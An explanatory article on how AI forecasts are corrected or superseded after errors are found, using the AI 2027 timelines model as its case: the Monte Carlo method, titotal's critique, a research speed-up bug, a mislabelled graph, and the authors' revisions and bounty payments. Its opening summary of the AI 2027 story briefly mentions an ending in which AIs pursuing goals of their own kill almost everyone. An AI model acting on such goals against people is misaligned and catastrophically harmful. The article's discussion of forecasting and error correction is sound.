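# Correcting, retracting and withdrawing published AI forecasts after errors are found in their models

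## What is an AI forecast made of, and what counts as an error in it?

An AI forecast is a published estimate of when AI systems will reach some level of ability, or how likely they are to reach it by a given date. Many of these forecasts rest on small quantitative models made up of a few series of measurements, some assumptions about how the trends will continue, and a computer program that turns both into a spread of possible dates. The public usually sees only a single year. If a reader later finds a mistake in the program or the assumptions, the forecasters must choose whether to correct the work, retract it, replace it or leave it standing with a note. Their readers must judge how much of the conclusion still holds. Both decisions depend on which part of the forecast has the problem and whether that problem counts as an error.

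The best documented case began in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years of AI from a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. In the story, AI systems at a fictional American company take over coding early in 2027 and by the end of that year have improved themselves into superintelligence, far better than the best humans at every mental task. The story has two endings. In one, the company races on, and AIs with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down and its AIs turn out to share human aims. Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, lists five research supplements to the story, on compute, timelines, takeoff (how fast AI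 improves once it can do the coding), AI goals and security. The team promised $100 on the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page to anyone who found an error. Readers did find errors in the timelines supplement, which is also a good example to examine because its parameters and code were published.

### The parts, in order

A forecast starts with an event, which must be defined precisely enough for people to agree later whether it happened. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) forecasts when the first "superhuman coder" will be developed. By its definition, a company with a superhuman coder could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks on average 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The forecast assumes no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no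 serious break in supply chains, so it would not apply if a government halted AI development in 2027.

Next come the input data. Here they were "time horizons" from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. METR collects tasks, times skilled people on them (or estimates the time), and has each AI attempt them. As METR (2026) explains in a March analysis, it then fits a curve for the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$:

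$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

The fitted $h$ is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, its 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is $h \cdot (1/4)^{1/\beta}$, which is always shorter. Lifland and Jurkovic started their forecast from the 80% horizon of the Anthropic model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes. The "data" in the forecast were therefore already the output of somebody else's model and carried that model's uncertainty. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put its usual error bars at a factor of about two in each direction, and wider for the newest systems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled METR's November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the full title adds that they are getting harder to measure.

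Sub-models turn the data into inputs for the rest of the forecast. The simpler of the supplement's two methods counts how many times AI's time horizon must double to reach that of a superhuman coder. Lifland's middle estimate was that such a coder would need a horizon of ten years on tasks like METR's. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 80,000 times the starting horizon of 15 minutes, or a little over 16 doublings. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, they take about 73 months. If growth is superexponential, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take about 37 months, or half as long. Further sub-models adjust for cost and speed, for AI accelerating AI research, and for the lead that companies' internal systems have over their public ones. The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from the date when AI tops out on a set of research tasks called RE-Bench and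 adds time for everything that separates the benchmark from the real job, such as huge codebases or the lack of automatic feedback.

Each sub-model has parameters, and it matters whether someone measured or guessed them. The 15 minutes came from measurement. The 4.5 months was a judgement between measured trends: 7 months per doubling over 2019–2025, 3.5 months since 2024, and 2.5 months on another benchmark. The required horizon was a guess, and Lifland gave an 80% chance that it lay between one month and 1,200 years. Jurkovic's middle guess was a month and a half, more than six doublings below Lifland's. Lifland put 45% on exponential growth, 45% on superexponential and 10% on something slower. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said superexponential growth had seemed right to him, but he gave exponential growth similar weight because he was unsure of the empirical support and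 other people disagreed.

### Simulation, median and mode

Forecasters usually turn all those guesses into a date with Monte Carlo simulation. The program draws a value for every uncertain parameter, computes an arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that give a particular year becomes the probability for that year.

A toy version with two unknowns is enough to see what comes out. Suppose that on 1 January 2026 a milestone is 4, 5 or 15 doublings away, that a doubling takes 4, 5 or 12 months, and that all nine combinations are equally likely. The months until arrival are then:

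| | 4 months each | 5 months each | 12 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 doublings | 16 | 20 | 48 |
| 5 doublings | 20 | 25 | 60 |
| 15 doublings | 60 | 75 | 180 |

Three of the nine outcomes fall in 2027, more than in any other year, so 2027 is the mode. The median is 48 months, the end of 2029, with four outcomes sooner and four later. Multiplying the two middle values instead of running the simulation gives 25 months, or early 2028. All three are valid summaries of the same forecast. The median is the latest because slow outcomes can take very long, while there is a limit to how early an outcome can come.

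In the real model, the mode also came before the median. In April 2025 the doubling-counting method had its mode in 2026 and its median in August 2027, with an 80% interval from late 2025 to 2039. The benchmarks and gaps method had its mode in 2027 and its median in December 2028. Newspapers later compared the old mode with a new median and reported the difference as a delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tried to clear up this confusion.

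### From the model to the headline

Few forecasters adopt their model's output unchanged as their final forecast. Lifland's all-things-considered median for the arrival of the superhuman coder was 2030, two or three years later than either method's output, because he gave some weight to the model being mistaken or missing factors, and some to other ways of estimating the date. Jurkovic's median was 2028, and the median for the forecasters supplied by the firm FutureSearch was 2033. Fixing the code therefore changes the model's output by a definite amount, but the forecaster still has to decide how far to move the final forecast.

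A forecast's headline estimate is the one the public remembers, and AI 2027 had its estimate in the title. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

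The story itself was mostly not an illustration of the model, although it looks like one. Lifland told AXRP that the compute forecast went more or less straight into the scenario, but that the timelines supplement came late, when moving the plot by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. The supplement served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning. They also thought many of the story's details were individually improbable. Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs develop. An error in the timelines code therefore does not automatically carry over into the plot, and a vivid plot is not evidence for the model.

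### Six things that people call errors

The most clear-cut error is a coding bug, where the program computes something other than what its author intended. A bug in the AI 2027 timelines code shifted one method's median by about nine months. METR made a similar error, which it calls a modelling mistake. Until 3 March 2026, its fitting procedure included a penalty term that made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent AI systems by up to 20%. Forecasters can settle this kind of error without a view about the future of AI, by fixing the code, rerunning the program and reporting the difference.

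Errors in input data can make a forecast wrong even when its own code is correct. When METR (2026) released a new version of its time horizons in January, it removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the description was confusing, an AI could cheat, or the scoring had errors. Every forecast built on the old horizons had relied on those tasks. Imprecise data are different from wrong data. METR discloses that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Changing the starting horizon by a factor of two moves the forecast by one doubling time, about 4.5 months in Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method, which is small compared with their disagreement about the required horizon.

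Sometimes the code is correct but the write-up misdescribes it. To a reader this looks the same as a bug, because they can see only that the text and code disagree. Which one needs fixing depends on what the authors intended. A mild example is the 4.5-month doubling time, which the original table labelled "as of Mar 2025". In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added that they had meant it as a long-term trend. Correcting a description doesn't change any results, but a critic who relied on the old wording may have spent days criticizing a model the authors never ran.

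An assumption without adequate support is much harder to settle, because the data may not show whether it is right. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four growth curves that fit METR's measurements equally well but give very different forecasts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed a different assumption, that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, the relationship was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is a problem for any method that treats all doublings as equal steps. By August 2026, the forecasters Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had themselves listed the required horizon and the superexponential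 curve as "huge weaknesses" of the approach in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

A weak assumption counts as an error when the author presents it as a finding or gives a reason for it that does not hold up. If the author labels it as a guess, gives a range and indicates how much depends on it, the evidence is thin but fairly presented. The size of its effect on the forecast does not show whether it is an error. In METR's March analysis, using other reasonable curve shapes lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, more than the outright mistake had, but METR treats those alternatives as choices.

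New data can also make an estimate outdated even if it was reasonable when its author made it. METR's figure for the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old task suite and 131 on the new one. Someone who used 165 in 2025 made no mistake, because the relevant standard is what a careful person could have known at the time. The same standard applies to final judgements. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's whole coding staff, moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in about three months. Leaving the old number up as though it were current would be a fault in maintaining the forecast, not in the original work. Real revisions usually combine new data with corrections. METR's new suite, for example, added tasks and removed defective ones.

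Finally, a forecast may not come true. Someone who gives a 30% chance to each of ten events should expect about seven of them not to happen, and an 80% interval should miss about one time in five. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, so he thought one was less likely than not by the end of 2027. If none exists by then, that would count against the title more than against his forecast. A single outcome still provides some evidence. If one forecaster gave an event a 90% chance and another gave it 30%, and it does not happen, the outcome favours the second forecaster by seven to one. But it takes many forecasts to show whether events that someone gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

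Whether a forecast comes true does not prove whether the work behind it was sound. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and warned that their modelling might contain errors. If it does arrive then, the old headline will look right even though the 2025 code contained a bug.

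### What forecasters can do about an error

The possible responses have names that people often use loosely. In what follows they mean these things:

- A *correction* is a public, dated change to a work that stays in force. Four days after publication, Lifland's table of final forecasts had the upper end of one interval changed from 2050 to "later than 2050", with a note in the cell recording the edit.
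- A *silent edit* is a change made without telling readers. The same alteration to the same cell, minus the note, would have been one.
- A *retraction* is a public notice that readers should no longer rely on a work's findings. Suppose a journal learns that a forecasting paper used mislabelled data throughout: it marks the paper "retracted", explains why, and normally keeps it readable. Publishers have their own rules for when an error is bad enough.
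- A *withdrawal* takes the work out of circulation, with or without an explanation, as when a think tank deletes a forecast from its website and leaves a dead link.
- *Supersession* replaces a forecast with a newer one and keeps the old one as a record. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* offers its original March 2025 estimates alongside the current version, each under its own label.

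A forecast can be both corrected and superseded. The timelines supplement has dated corrections in its text and a notice at the top, from December 2025, pointing to a replacement model. But when a forecast is only superseded, readers can't tell whether it contained a mistake or had just gone out of date.

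## What errors were found in the AI 2027 timelines model?

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes online as titotal published the most detailed examination of the timelines supplement, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. He read the roughly 300-line program, turned its rules into equations, and ran them backwards to see whether they matched the past. Lifland checked a draft for factual mistakes and immediately accepted some of the criticisms. In December, he and Kokotajlo addressed them point by point in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. By then the two sides agreed about one serious bug and several smaller faults, but they still disagreed about how fast AI's time horizon will grow, which affects the forecast date more than anything else in the model.

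### How the two methods reach a date

The simpler method, time-horizon extension, starts by estimating how long the doublings AI still needs will take. On Lifland's middle values, they take 73 months on the exponential path and 37 on the superexponential path. Lifland and Jurkovic added about 4 months for cost and speed. They measured all these times in "2024-months", or months of progress at the 2024 rate.

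The program then converts 2024-months into calendar months, on the theory that AI will speed up AI research. It treats half of AI progress as coming from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and it speeds up only the algorithmic half. The size of the speed-up is the "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 2 means that researchers with AI help improve algorithms twice as fast as they would without it. The multiplier starts at about 1.1 and, in Lifland's version, reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Once AI has covered a fraction $x$ of the distance, the program sets it to

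$$m(x)=1.1\times\left(\frac{8.5}{1.1}\right)^{x}$$

and AI advances at $(m+1)/2$ times the 2024 rate, which is 1.05 times at the start and 4.75 times at the end. The simulation moves forward a day at a time until it has covered the whole distance. It then subtracts about a month for the companies' internal lead. With the middle values, the 41 2024-months of the superexponential path shrink to about 21 calendar months, and the 77 of the exponential path shrink to about 40. The speed-up roughly halves the wait on either path, so a mistake in it affects every run.

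Benchmarks and gaps, the method Lifland trusted more, starts later and has more steps. It uses five of the seven tasks in METR's RE-Bench. In early 2025 the best AI scored about 0.6 on them and the median person scored 0.66 when given eight hours, while the forecast puts the very best person at about 1.5. The method estimates when an AI will reach 1.5, and then how much longer it will take to handle coding projects of about half a working month under tidy conditions. Lifland's middle estimate for that second step was 18 months. The method then adds time for each remaining difficulty. Lifland allowed 3 months for large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made feedback, 1.4 for handling several projects at once, 1.7 for specialist knowledge, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything he had forgotten. These add up to 24.5 months, and the same kind of speed-up then shortens the total.

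### The curve that reaches infinity

Lifland and Jurkovic gave the rule for superexponential growth in one sentence, without an equation, so titotal worked the equation out. Let $H_0$ be the starting horizon, $T_0$ the length of the first doubling, and $a$ the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the one before. Then $n$ doublings take

$$t=T_0\left[1+(1-a)+\dots+(1-a)^{n-1}\right]=\frac{T_0}{a}\left[1-(1-a)^n\right]$$

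Rearranging gives $(1-a)^n=1-at/T_0$, and therefore $n=\ln(1-at/T_0)/\ln(1-a)$. The horizon after $n$ doublings is $H_0\cdot 2^n$, so

$$H(t)=H_0\left(1-\frac{a\,t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-a)}$$

With $H_0$ = 15 minutes, $T_0$ = 4.5 months and $a$ = 0.1, this is 15 minutes times $(1-t/45)^{-6.58}$, with $t$ in months. The exponent is negative, so the horizon grows without limit as the bracket shrinks towards zero. Before any speed-up from automated research, it goes like this:

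| Months from the start | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 38 hours |
| 36 | 5 work-years |
| 42 | 6,800 work-years |
| 45 | infinite |

The curve reaches infinity at $t=T_0/a$, whatever the value of $H_0$. Infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so AI would complete however many it still needs within that time. As titotal put it, you could start from a horizon of a nanosecond and require one of a trillion years, and a superhuman coder would still arrive before the end of 2029. For later dates the formula gives complex numbers, which have no meaning as time horizons. That alone doesn't make the model wrong. The program only computes the time needed for a finite number of doublings, and titotal accepted that a formula can break down eventually and still be a fair approximation for a few years. But he wanted strong evidence for such an odd curve,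 and didn't find any.

A Reddit user had already tried a version of this in the actual simulation, replacing the 15-minute start with 15 nanoseconds and changing nothing else. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035. The formula explains both results. Starting 60 billion times lower adds almost 36 doublings. In 2024-months, these take another 161 on the exponential path but fewer than 8 on the superexponential path. The superexponential runs therefore kept the most likely date in place, while the exponential runs moved the median later.

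The AI Futures Project accepted the mathematics but objected to the test because it thought the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is. If doublings get easier as horizons lengthen, they must have been harder at short horizons, so a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling. For a 15-nanosecond start, undoing 36 rounds of 10% shortening makes the first doubling about 16 years long, and the horizon takes more than 160 years to become infinite. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi thought the test did show something wrong with the program, but that it was irrelevant while the start stayed fixed at 15 minutes.

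That seems right for the published dates. But the ten-year mark on this path depends almost entirely on $T_0$ and $a$, and doubling or halving the measured 15 minutes moves it by less than a month. titotal also complained that the model treated the 15 minutes as exact. The AI Futures Project replied that adding uncertainty would make little difference, and this arithmetic supports that.

### Where the 10% came from

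The April model set $a$ to exactly 0.1 in every superexponential run, although it drew most of its other inputs from wide ranges. titotal called it crazy to fix one of the model's most influential numbers this way. With Lifland's middle values for the other inputs, reaching a ten-year horizon takes 37 months if $a$ is 0.1, 51 months if it is 0.05, and 28 months if it is 0.15.

Lifland conceded the point, telling AXRP in 2026 that the old procedure was "crude" and that he had picked the figure because it seemed roughly reasonable. For the later model, he tried to improve on this by first writing down how much harder some jumps in task length felt than others, then working out what value of $a$ his answers implied. Comparing the jump from 1 to 4 hours with the jump from 1 to 4 weeks gave about 7%, and comparing 1 to 4 weeks with 1 to 4 years gave about 30%. So by his own intuition, no single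 value of $a$ was right for the whole curve. He kept the formula anyway, with a middle value of 8%, because he found nothing better that was equally simple.

Leaving out uncertainty about $a$ barely changed the median forecasts. When Lifland added it in May 2025, both methods' medians moved one month later, according to Lifland and Jurkovic's table of changes, which is within the simulation's noise. The shift was small because runs with a larger $a$ finish sooner and offset those with a smaller $a$, and because many runs are not superexponential from the start. titotal was right that the value of $a$ matters a great deal, but the omission mainly hid how much the forecast depended on a guess.

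### Should growth be superexponential at all?

Lifland gave the superexponential path a 45% probability, and Jurkovic gave it 40%. titotal reviewed the arguments for that path in the April write-up and found none of them good enough.

The AI 2027 timelines forecast got the direction of one effect wrong. It suggested that companies were releasing AIs sooner after finishing them, and that accounting for this would make the trend look more superexponential. Suppose a company releases two AIs a year apart, and finished the first seven months before its release but the second only one month before. It finished them 18 months apart, so progress was slower than the release dates suggest. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

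Another reason was that the trend in METR's measurements had recently sped up. titotal replied that this could be a blip or the start of a new steady rate. He also fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. The curves look almost the same over the past, but by 2030 one has gone to infinity and the other gives a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project liked this demonstration and agreed that the recent speed-up was weak evidence. It now relies on two conceptual arguments.

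The first argument is that AI should eventually have an infinite horizon, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no length at which it starts to fail too often. METR's researchers had made the same observation. If AI reaches an infinite horizon after a finite amount of "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), its horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially, because an exponential never reaches infinity. titotal doubted that horizons should become infinite, since a literally infinite horizon seems to require tasks that would take a person forever. The disagreement is partly about definitions. The AI Futures Project takes an infinite horizon to mean that the AI matches people however long the task is, not that its ability is unlimited.

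The other argument is that going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialist knowledge, while going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year ones takes planning, breaking problems down and noticing mistakes. These skills carry over from one long task to another, so progress on long tasks should be faster. titotal thought long tasks would more likely be harder for AI, because the internet has many more examples and tutorials for short ones. He suggested that an amateur following tutorials might manage a week's job, but a year's job needs somebody with years of experience.

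Even if both arguments are correct, they mainly support the claim that growth must speed up eventually. The forecast depends on it speeding up before AI reaches a horizon of ten years, and by about 10% per doubling. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, though it thought this unlikely. Lifland's feeling that the acceleration starts somewhere between week-long and month-long tasks came from his own experience of coding. The end of the curve is also hard to picture. Under the formula, AI goes from a horizon of 1,000 work-years to one of 10,000 in about five weeks, and AI doing the research can't explain this, because the model counts that separately.

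In May 2025 Lifland changed the program so that growth could start exponential and turn superexponential later, because he thought the arguments for superexponential growth were stronger at longer horizons. titotal found the delayed version even harder to justify. Neither has moved towards the other's view since. Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted in December that their thinking had been underdeveloped in April, but concluded that they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. By the time of the AXRP interview, Lifland put it at about 90%.

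The argument about release dates was an error, because it supported the opposite conclusion. Giving 45% to a poorly supported possibility isn't an error in itself, since AI 2027 presented the figure as its authors' own judgement. The remaining evidence is thin, and two groups interpret it differently.

### The research speed-up, run backwards

titotal found the clearest error by running the speed-up formula into the past. The program never does this, but the formula allows it because "2024-months" can be negative. On Lifland's middle values, the multiplier falls below 1 within about four months, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down compared with having no AI at all. The formula also implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic estimated in the same write-up that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. The forecast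 set its starting multiplier to 1.1 to match that estimate, but the speed-up since 2022 depends on the ratio of the 2025 multiplier to the 2022 one.

Zvi called the objection "technically correct" and wondered how much it mattered. titotal's own conclusion was that the equation was bad and unjustified. Lifland's explanation was that the program contained a bug. He had meant only the part of the multiplier above 1 to grow exponentially:

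$$m(x)=1+0.1\times\left(\frac{7.5}{0.1}\right)^{x}$$

The corrected multiplier can never fall below 1. It is 1.87 halfway to the superhuman coder, compared with 3.06 in the published code. With the middle values, the superexponential path takes about 27 calendar months instead of 21, and the exponential path takes about 50 instead of 40. The bug shifted the full simulation's median by about nine months.

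Lifland admitted that the write-up was too vague to prove what he had intended. His best evidence is that the original code stored the multipliers with 1 already subtracted, which would be strange if he had meant to use them without subtracting 1. This evidence is fairly convincing, but the published dates were too early whether the error was a bug or a bad assumption.

The AI Futures Project then tested the intended formula against estimates by six people, including Lifland and Kokotajlo, of how much earlier AIs had sped up research. The formula roughly matched their average. This is a useful consistency check, but it compares guesses with other guesses, because nobody had measured the speed-up.

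The bug also distorted how well the model reproduced METR's past measurements. titotal had found that the superexponential path fitted them badly and the exponential path somewhat better. Fixing the bug made the superexponential path fit much better and the exponential path fit worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo attributed the good fit largely to luck, since they had never run the model backwards before publishing it. They wrote that they would have found the bug themselves if they had.

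titotal also objected to the name of the exponential path, because the speed-up applies there too. On the published settings, a doubling that nominally takes 4.5 months takes 4.3 at the start and less than one by the end. The authors had meant that growth was exponential relative to effective compute. They found this hard to convey, and in December they added a note to the table that the label applies before AI research automation.

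The same formula had a larger problem, which remained after the bug was fixed. It treated a doubling of researchers' speed as a doubling of the rate of progress, however much they had already discovered. The April model therefore ignored that each improvement takes more work as researchers use up the easy ones. Lifland gave AXRP the extreme case of an AI that made research a million times faster, which would still achieve very little if algorithms were already close to the best possible. Correcting this in May, after suggestions from another reader, Peter Johnson, moved the time-horizon method's median by 13 months, more than fixing the bug did. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the old model, smaller speed-ups before full automation are again a significant reason for later dates.

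### The RE-Bench fit that the simulation never used

To estimate when AI would reach 1.5 on RE-Bench, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores so far. Such a curve levels off at a ceiling, which can't be estimated reliably from the data until scores start to flatten. They assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, and the fit gave a date in 2026. When titotal let the software choose the ceiling, it came out close to the score AI had already reached, which meant AI would never reach 1.5. He didn't believe this result, but used it to show that the date came from the assumed ceiling. Lifland and Jurkovic had decent grounds for their assumption, since METR's own estimates of the highest achievable scores averaged 1.67, which is below 2.0 but clearly above 1.5.

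titotal then looked for the fit in the simulation code and found nothing. The program takes its dates for RE-Bench directly from the forecasters. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026, while the fit gave roughly early 2026 to early 2027.

titotal first called this a clear-cut falsehood, on the grounds that the write-up left out the dates the program really used. He was wrong about that. The dates were in a table in the RE-Bench section, and he had been looking at a later summary. After the authors pointed this out he corrected the article with a visible note, apologised, and withdrew the word "falsehood". He kept the weaker complaint that a reader would naturally think the fitted curve went into the simulation.

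The weaker complaint is valid. The AI Futures Project denied misrepresenting anything, because the write-up showed different dates for two forecasters, which a single fitted curve could not have produced. But it agreed that the text was unclear, and said the fit had informed the dates without fully determining them. Zvi defended using a calculation as a guide and then setting it aside, but thought this should have been disclosed in the write-up.

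They said they departed from the fit because no new record score had appeared in early 2025, so the fit was probably a little too fast. That reason supports later dates, but Jurkovic's interval was earlier than the fit. In the December reply, Lifland explained only his own adjustment, which allowed for more uncertainty, so nobody has explained Jurkovic's.

This reflects a broader disagreement about using judgement in a model. titotal counted nine parameters in the full time-horizon method and about five more in the other method, against 11 data points from METR, and warned of overfitting. The AI Futures Project replied that if it left out a factor it believed in, it would have to adjust the result by intuition afterwards, and that putting the guess in the model is more transparent. Zvi added that the authors hadn't chosen many of these numbers to fit past data. That weakens the charge of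 overfitting but doesn't supply the missing evidence for them. Putting a guess in a labelled table does make it easier to criticise, provided readers can tell it is a guess. The authors partly accepted this, and in December they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

The rest of the method had some unresolved problems. After RE-Bench, the middle estimate for the doubling time drops to about 3 months, even in runs that are supposed to be exponential. The authors agreed that they had handled this badly. Lifland's allowance for large codebases also assumed 3-month doublings at a stage when the superexponential path would already be down to 1.2 months, and Lifland replied that titotal might be right. It is more puzzling that Lifland and Jurkovic differed by a factor of 80 on the horizon required in the simpler method, yet chose the same half-month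 threshold here. This is partly because Lifland's ten years had to cover difficulties that this method lists separately, but that doesn't explain why the two agreed exactly. titotal found this strange but didn't pursue it, Zvi thought it deserved more attention, and the December reply doesn't address it.

One of titotal's own comparisons was wrong because the original description of this method was unclear. He plotted the method's curves against METR's measurements, but the method defines horizons by how long top experts take, while METR's figures come from less specialised people. The forecasters estimated that a fair comparison would raise the curves by a factor of about five. In December they added an explanation of the difference, with an apology.

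### The publicised graph

Many readers who never saw the simulation code did see a graph in a side note to the AI 2027 story, which shows a steep curve rising through METR's measurements to a superhuman coder in early 2027. Alexander and Kokotajlo later shared versions with newer AIs added, as early and tentative signs that the forecast was on track. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but titotal noticed that the model used 10%. He also found a data point plotted at 30 minutes instead of 15. When he asked about the curve, Lifland confirmed that the timelines model had not produced it and that it was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast.

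Well after the critique, the forecasters found that the curve didn't match its caption either. A bug had applied the 15% rule to doublings of the horizon's logarithm rather than of the horizon itself. Doubling a horizon of 4 minutes gives 8, but doubling its logarithm gives 16, and each later jump is bigger. The faulty curve lay at the edge of the real model's range of results. Its horizons were too long for 2025, but it ended up in about the same place by the start of 2027.

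The AI Futures Project apologised for the bug and agreed that it should have plotted a real run or labelled the curve more clearly. Lifland had meant to replace the curve before publication but ran out of time. The group thought titotal had overstated the problem, though. They argued that the curve was steeper in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so comparing new AIs with the model itself would have made the evidence for short timelines look stronger. This is probably true of how fast horizons were doubling, but they granted that the comparison is weak evidence about whether growth is superexponential. It also means that a new AI that landed on the published curve was well above the model's central path, even though some readers took the match as a success for the model.

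### Conceded, disputed, unanswered

Several points fit more than one kind of error, and the table below lists each under the one that mattered most. "Conceded" means the authors accepted the fault, even if they thought it unimportant.

| Point | Kind of error | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Research speed-up falls below 1 in the past | Coding bug | Conceded |
| Speed-up ignores diminishing returns | Unsupported assumption | Conceded |
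| Earlier releases as a sign of acceleration | Unsupported assumption | Conceded |
| Each doubling exactly 10% shorter, with no uncertainty | Unsupported assumption | Conceded |
| Large weight on superexponential growth | Unsupported assumption | Disputed |
| Infinity on the same date from any starting horizon | Unsupported assumption | Disputed |
| No uncertainty about the 15-minute start | Imprecise data | Disputed, as too small to matter |
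| "Exponential" path that also accelerates | Misdescription | Wording conceded, misrepresentation disputed |
| RE-Bench fit absent from the simulation | Misdescription | Wording conceded, use of judgement disputed |
| Jurkovic's RE-Bench dates earlier than the fit | Unsupported assumption | Unanswered |
| Same half-month threshold from both forecasters | Unsupported assumption | Unanswered |
| Publicised curve not from the model | Misdescription, with a separate bug | Conceded, importance disputed |

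## How did the AI 2027 authors respond, and how far did their forecasts move?

Lifland was already fixing the timelines model when titotal published his critique. Lifland told AXRP that Peter Johnson, who never wrote a long critique, had pointed out several problems to him soon after the April release. Lifland based a revised version on Johnson's suggestions, and more revisions followed. Over the next year and a half, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later by several years and then earlier again. It recorded most of these changes in dated notes, though often months after accepting that they were needed.

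### The May update that appeared in June

Lifland explained the first revision in an appendix to his and Jurkovic's page, under the heading "2025 May 7 update". He wrote the appendix alone and warned that his co-authors did not necessarily endorse it. He listed seven changes and estimated how far each moved the two methods' medians. The largest change, the allowance for diminishing returns, added 8 months to benchmarks and gaps and 13 months to the time-horizon method. Letting superexponential growth start later in a run added 5 months to the first method and took 1 month off the second. New schedules for the growth of computing power and research staff did not change the first and added 6 months to the second.

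Together the changes moved the time-horizon median from August 2027 to February 2029, and the benchmarks and gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030. Added separately, the effects of the changes come to 21 and 13 months, but the medians moved by 18 and 15. Lifland explained that each estimate came from 5,000 simulation runs and could be off by a month or two. The most likely year moved less, from 2026 to 2027 for the time-horizon method and from 2027 to a tie between 2027 and 2028 for benchmarks and gaps. Lifland described the new forecasts as "noticeably but not greatly longer".

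This was a good correction in most respects. It gave a date, reasons, effect sizes, a link to the changed code and credit to Johnson, and it kept the old numbers next to the new ones. But nobody announced it, and titotal had written most of his critique against the April version. He reported that the site changed on 8 June, a month after the date on the update. Replying to him later that month, Lifland apologised for "quietly updating" the forecast and said the team had meant to announce the change soon. He added that Kokotajlo and others on the team had not yet reviewed the new version in depth or incorporated it into their own views.

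The edit was only partly silent. Anyone who opened the page after 8 June could see exactly what Lifland had changed, but people who had read it in April had no reason to go back. The date was also misleading, because a new reader would assume the longer forecasts had been public since early May.

In the same reply, Lifland also said that he and Kokotajlo had not looked closely at titotal's section on the research speed-up, and probably never would, because most of it concerned the April model. But that section described the symptoms of the nine-month bug, which was still in the May model.

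### The bounty and the first reply

Replying in June for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland awarded titotal $500, five times what the project had promised for finding an error. He named three mistakes that earned the reward: the publicised graph that didn't come from the model, the backwards argument about release dates, and an inconsistency between the RE-Bench dates and the time-horizon trend. He did not list the speed-up bug, so the project decided on the reward before it understood titotal's most consequential finding. Johnson also received $500, according to the AI Futures Project's December response.

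In the same reply, Lifland wrote that the critique was not strong enough to overturn the conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, "nor to significantly move our overall median". He later kept that sentence but added in brackets that he now thought it plausible that changes resulting from the critique would move the median significantly.

The AI Futures Project's January 2026 history of the forecasts gives Lifland's median for AGI as 2031 in April 2025 and 2033 in July. (By AGI the group means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.) The history attributes the July change to "corrections to our timelines model and downlift". "Downlift" probably refers to METR's finding that summer that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. Nobody has said how much of the two-year change came from each, or whether Johnson's points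 mattered more than titotal's. The history cites a public statement for Lifland's next change, in November, but none for the July one, so many readers may not have known about the July change until January.

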